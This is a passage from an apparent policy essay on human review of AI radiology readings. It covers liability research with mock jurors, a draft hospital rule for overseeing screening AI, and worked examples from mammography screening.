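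The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they have little control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A radiologist who has to confirm hundreds of AI readings a day, with a few seconds for each, would be in that position. They could be blamed for errors because they signed the reports, even though the hospital set the pace and the company set the AI's threshold.

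In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price similarly argue that policymakers add a person to make up for a machine's weakness and expect to get the strengths of both, when the combination has problems of its own, such as a reviewer with too little time or practice. They recommend regulating the person and machine as a system instead of just requiring that a person be present.

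Most of the policies Green discusses concern fields such as policing and welfare, where the usual worry is that officials will follow a bad algorithm, whereas clinicians reading scans often reject a good one. Green's criticism still applies, because in both cases the rule assumes that people can tell when to rely on the algorithm, and nobody has tested whether they can.

The evidence on scans doesn't support the stronger conclusion that human review is useless. Letting radiologists overrule the AI prevented far more errors than it caused on brain scans in Moscow, but caused more than it prevented in the prostate study. A rule that assumes review always helps, or never does, would be wrong in one of these settings. Green's remedy fits this evidence better than a ban on review would. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the oversight it proposes works, and the public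 would have a say in whether to accept the agency's case.

### What review is for besides accuracy

Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes other than correcting errors. Crootof and colleagues list several, including accountability and respect for the dignity of the person affected. Average accuracy doesn't measure any of these, but most of them don't require a clinician to check every scan.

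A harmed patient needs someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. A signature on the report provides that only if the signer had a real chance to notice the mistake. For scans that the AI decides alone, the manager who approved the arrangement could answer for the decision.

Appeal requires a human reading for patients who ask for one, which costs little if few ask. Consent requires someone to tell patients that an AI may read their scan alone. European law has a gap here, because the Article 26 duty to inform people about AI involved in decisions about them covers a separate list of uses, not AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

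A stronger reason for people to read scans regularly is that they can catch failures nobody foresaw. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught some miscalculated scores because they looked at the families' records themselves. Checking a random sample of scans can reveal a fault that affects many patients, but it will probably miss a rare disease that the AI was never built to find. A hospital that worries about rare diseases therefore has a good reason to keep a person looking at every scan, even if that person doesn't improve the detection of common diseases.

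Public trust can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Suppose a service screens 40,000 women a year and finds six cancers per 1,000. If attendance fell by one per cent because women did not want AI alone to read their mammograms, 400 women would stay away, and screening would find two or three fewer cancers. A service could measure the effect on attendance by introducing AI-only reading at some sites before others.

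Some people believe that a patient who may have cancer is owed a human judgement, even a less accurate one. An audit can't refute that belief, but the loss of accuracy should be public. In the prostate study, human judgement led to more missed cancers and more false alarms, and patients who knew this might reasonably prefer the AI.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with the AI

The threat of a lawsuit can influence clinicians as much as a hospital's rule does. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to imagine they were jurors. 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage, and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The table gives the share who sided with the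 patient.

| What the AI had done | Brain haemorrhage | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the disease | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI alarm did clearly worse than one who had no AI. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave no clear protection. With about 130 people in each group, these differences are uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way.

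Other participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, for example that half of its alarms were false. This made them more lenient towards the radiologist, most clearly in the haemorrhage case. A hospital that keeps good figures on its AI's false alarms may therefore give its radiologists a defence.

In a later experiment by the same group, about three quarters of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI's alarm visible. Only about half blamed one who read it before seeing the alarm and again afterwards. Studies of accuracy slightly favour showing the AI's result first, so the order that protects the radiologist in court may not be the better one for patients.

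The participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, and many countries don't use juries for medical claims. The experiments also describe only patients whose disease the radiologist had missed. They are decent evidence that dismissing a correct alarm looks bad afterwards, but much weaker evidence about how often real verdicts would change.

Even so, a clinician who expects to be judged this way has a reason to accept alarms they believe are false. The London panels dismissed the cancers of 93 women, any of whom could sue, while few healthy women recalled by mistake would sue over an unnecessary test. A panel member worried about lawsuits would therefore recall far more women, most of them healthy.

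Fear of a lawsuit makes clinicians less likely to reject correct AI alarms, so it could also save some patients. But like a general instruction to trust the AI, it makes them accept more false alarms too.

### A model requirement

The following draft is for a hospital or screening service. The figures in brackets are examples that each service would set for itself.

1. Clinicians review AI readings to reduce missed disease and false alarms. This service treats one missed cancer as equal to [10] false recalls. It lists any other purpose of review here, with a way to tell whether review achieves it.
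2. A clinician decides every case, except the types of case on a published list that the AI may decide alone. A patient or a treating doctor can always ask for a clinician's reading.
3. The reviewer is qualified to read this kind of scan without AI. The reviewer sees the AI's marks, its score next to the threshold, the clinical notes and any earlier scans. The service plans for [three] minutes per disputed case.
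4. The service compares clinicians' final decisions with the AI alone, using the weight in clause 1. If review does harm in some type of case, the service changes the review or adds that type to the list. Until the evidence is clear, a clinician decides.
5. The service records the AI reading, whether the reviewer opened it, the final decision and the reason for any override. It keeps these records until it knows what happened to the patient, and does not discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they reveal.
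6. A reviewer can reject the AI reading in any case. The lead radiologist can stop the system, and must do so if the share of scans it flags leaves the agreed limits. The service keeps enough readers to work without the AI for [three] months.
7. This rule expires on [date] unless the service renews it with new results. A new software version, threshold or scanner triggers an earlier review.

The most disputable choice is in clause 4, which leaves decisions with clinicians while the evidence is unclear. If the AI is better, the delay in relying on it will harm some patients. The reasons for accepting this are that early audits will miss rare failures, and that a service can remove human readers later more easily than it can rehire them. The expiry date in clause 7 stops the default from becoming permanent just because nobody collected the data.

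Clause 1 requires managers to publish how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer. They may not want to, but every threshold already implies such a figure, and a service that hasn't chosen one can't tell whether its reviewers are helping.

The promise in clause 5 is weaker than it looks, because a hospital can't stop a court from demanding its records. Clinicians who fear this may record vague reasons or agree with the AI. Some countries protect records that hospitals make to improve care, and a service should take legal advice on this before it starts.

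### The requirement in a screening service

Suppose a service screens 40,000 women a year with one human reader, an AI as the second reader and panels that settle the disputes. Suppose also that its results match the London study. (In England it would need a change to the guidance.)

Panels would overrule the AI's recall of about 2,100 women a year, of whom about 82 would have cancer and 2,024 would not. The service counts one missed cancer as equal to 10 false recalls, so the net benefit is 2,024 × 0.1 − 82, equivalent to avoiding about 120 missed cancers. By that standard, the service should let the panels keep the final decision. If it had counted a missed cancer as 30 false recalls, the result would be about −15, a slight harm. The benefit and harm balance at about 25.

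The service would not know its own figures for more than three years, because most of these cancers appear late. Until then, it would have to rely on studies from similar services. Meanwhile, it could test an option between recalling women and sending them home, by offering a random 500 of the 2,100 women an extra mammogram after a year. About 70 of the 2,100 would have a cancer that appears later, and about 17 of those 70 would be in the group of 500. The service could then see how many of the 17 cancers the extra mammogram found early.

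The time allowance in clause 3 is feasible. The panels would handle roughly 90 disputes a week, which would take a pair of readers four and a half hours at three minutes per dispute.

A fault in the AI's threshold would show up much sooner than missed cancers would. The AI would normally flag about 60 women a week, and chance alone would rarely push that above 82. The two London services started with a badly set threshold that would flag 87 to 95 women a week here, so a limit of 82 would probably catch the fault in the first week.

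A service can stop using its AI only if people are available to do the AI's work. Without the AI, this service's readers would have to do about 770 more readings a week, which would take about 13 hours at one minute each. If the service had let its spare readers go, the lead radiologist could not stop the AI without delaying women's results.

The service might later want the AI to clear the lowest-scoring half of mammograms without a radiologist. Clause 2 allows this once the evidence supports it. To gather that evidence, the service could first have radiologists read all 20,000 of those mammograms for a year, without acting on the AI's all-clears. Even if they found no cancer, the true rate could be as high as three cases a year. That figure excludes cancers the radiologists also missed, so the service would need to keep following the women afterwards.

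The table compares the draft with a rule that simply reads "a clinician must confirm every result".

| What happens | Under "a clinician must confirm every result" | Under the model requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A panel dismisses a correct AI alarm | The service has complied and may never learn of the mistake | The service records the reason and links it to the woman's later diagnosis |
| A bad threshold sharply increases the AI's alarms | Panels work through the extra alarms | The lead radiologist stops the AI, probably within a week |
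| Reviewers have 10 seconds per case | The service has complied | The service has broken clause 3 |
| Overrides turn out to do harm | Review continues unchanged | The service changes the review or gives those cases to the AI |
| The AI proves safe on clearly normal mammograms | A clinician still has to read them all | The service can add them to the list |
| An inspector checks compliance | The inspector looks for a signature | The inspector needs records and a statistician |

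The last row shows an advantage of the simpler rule, especially for small clinics. A clinic that reads 2,000 scans a year would need between three and nine years to collect the 780 disagreements that a sensitive audit requires. It could instead adopt the list of a larger service that uses the same software on similar patients, and do only the checks it can manage, such as tracking how many scans the AI flags each month.
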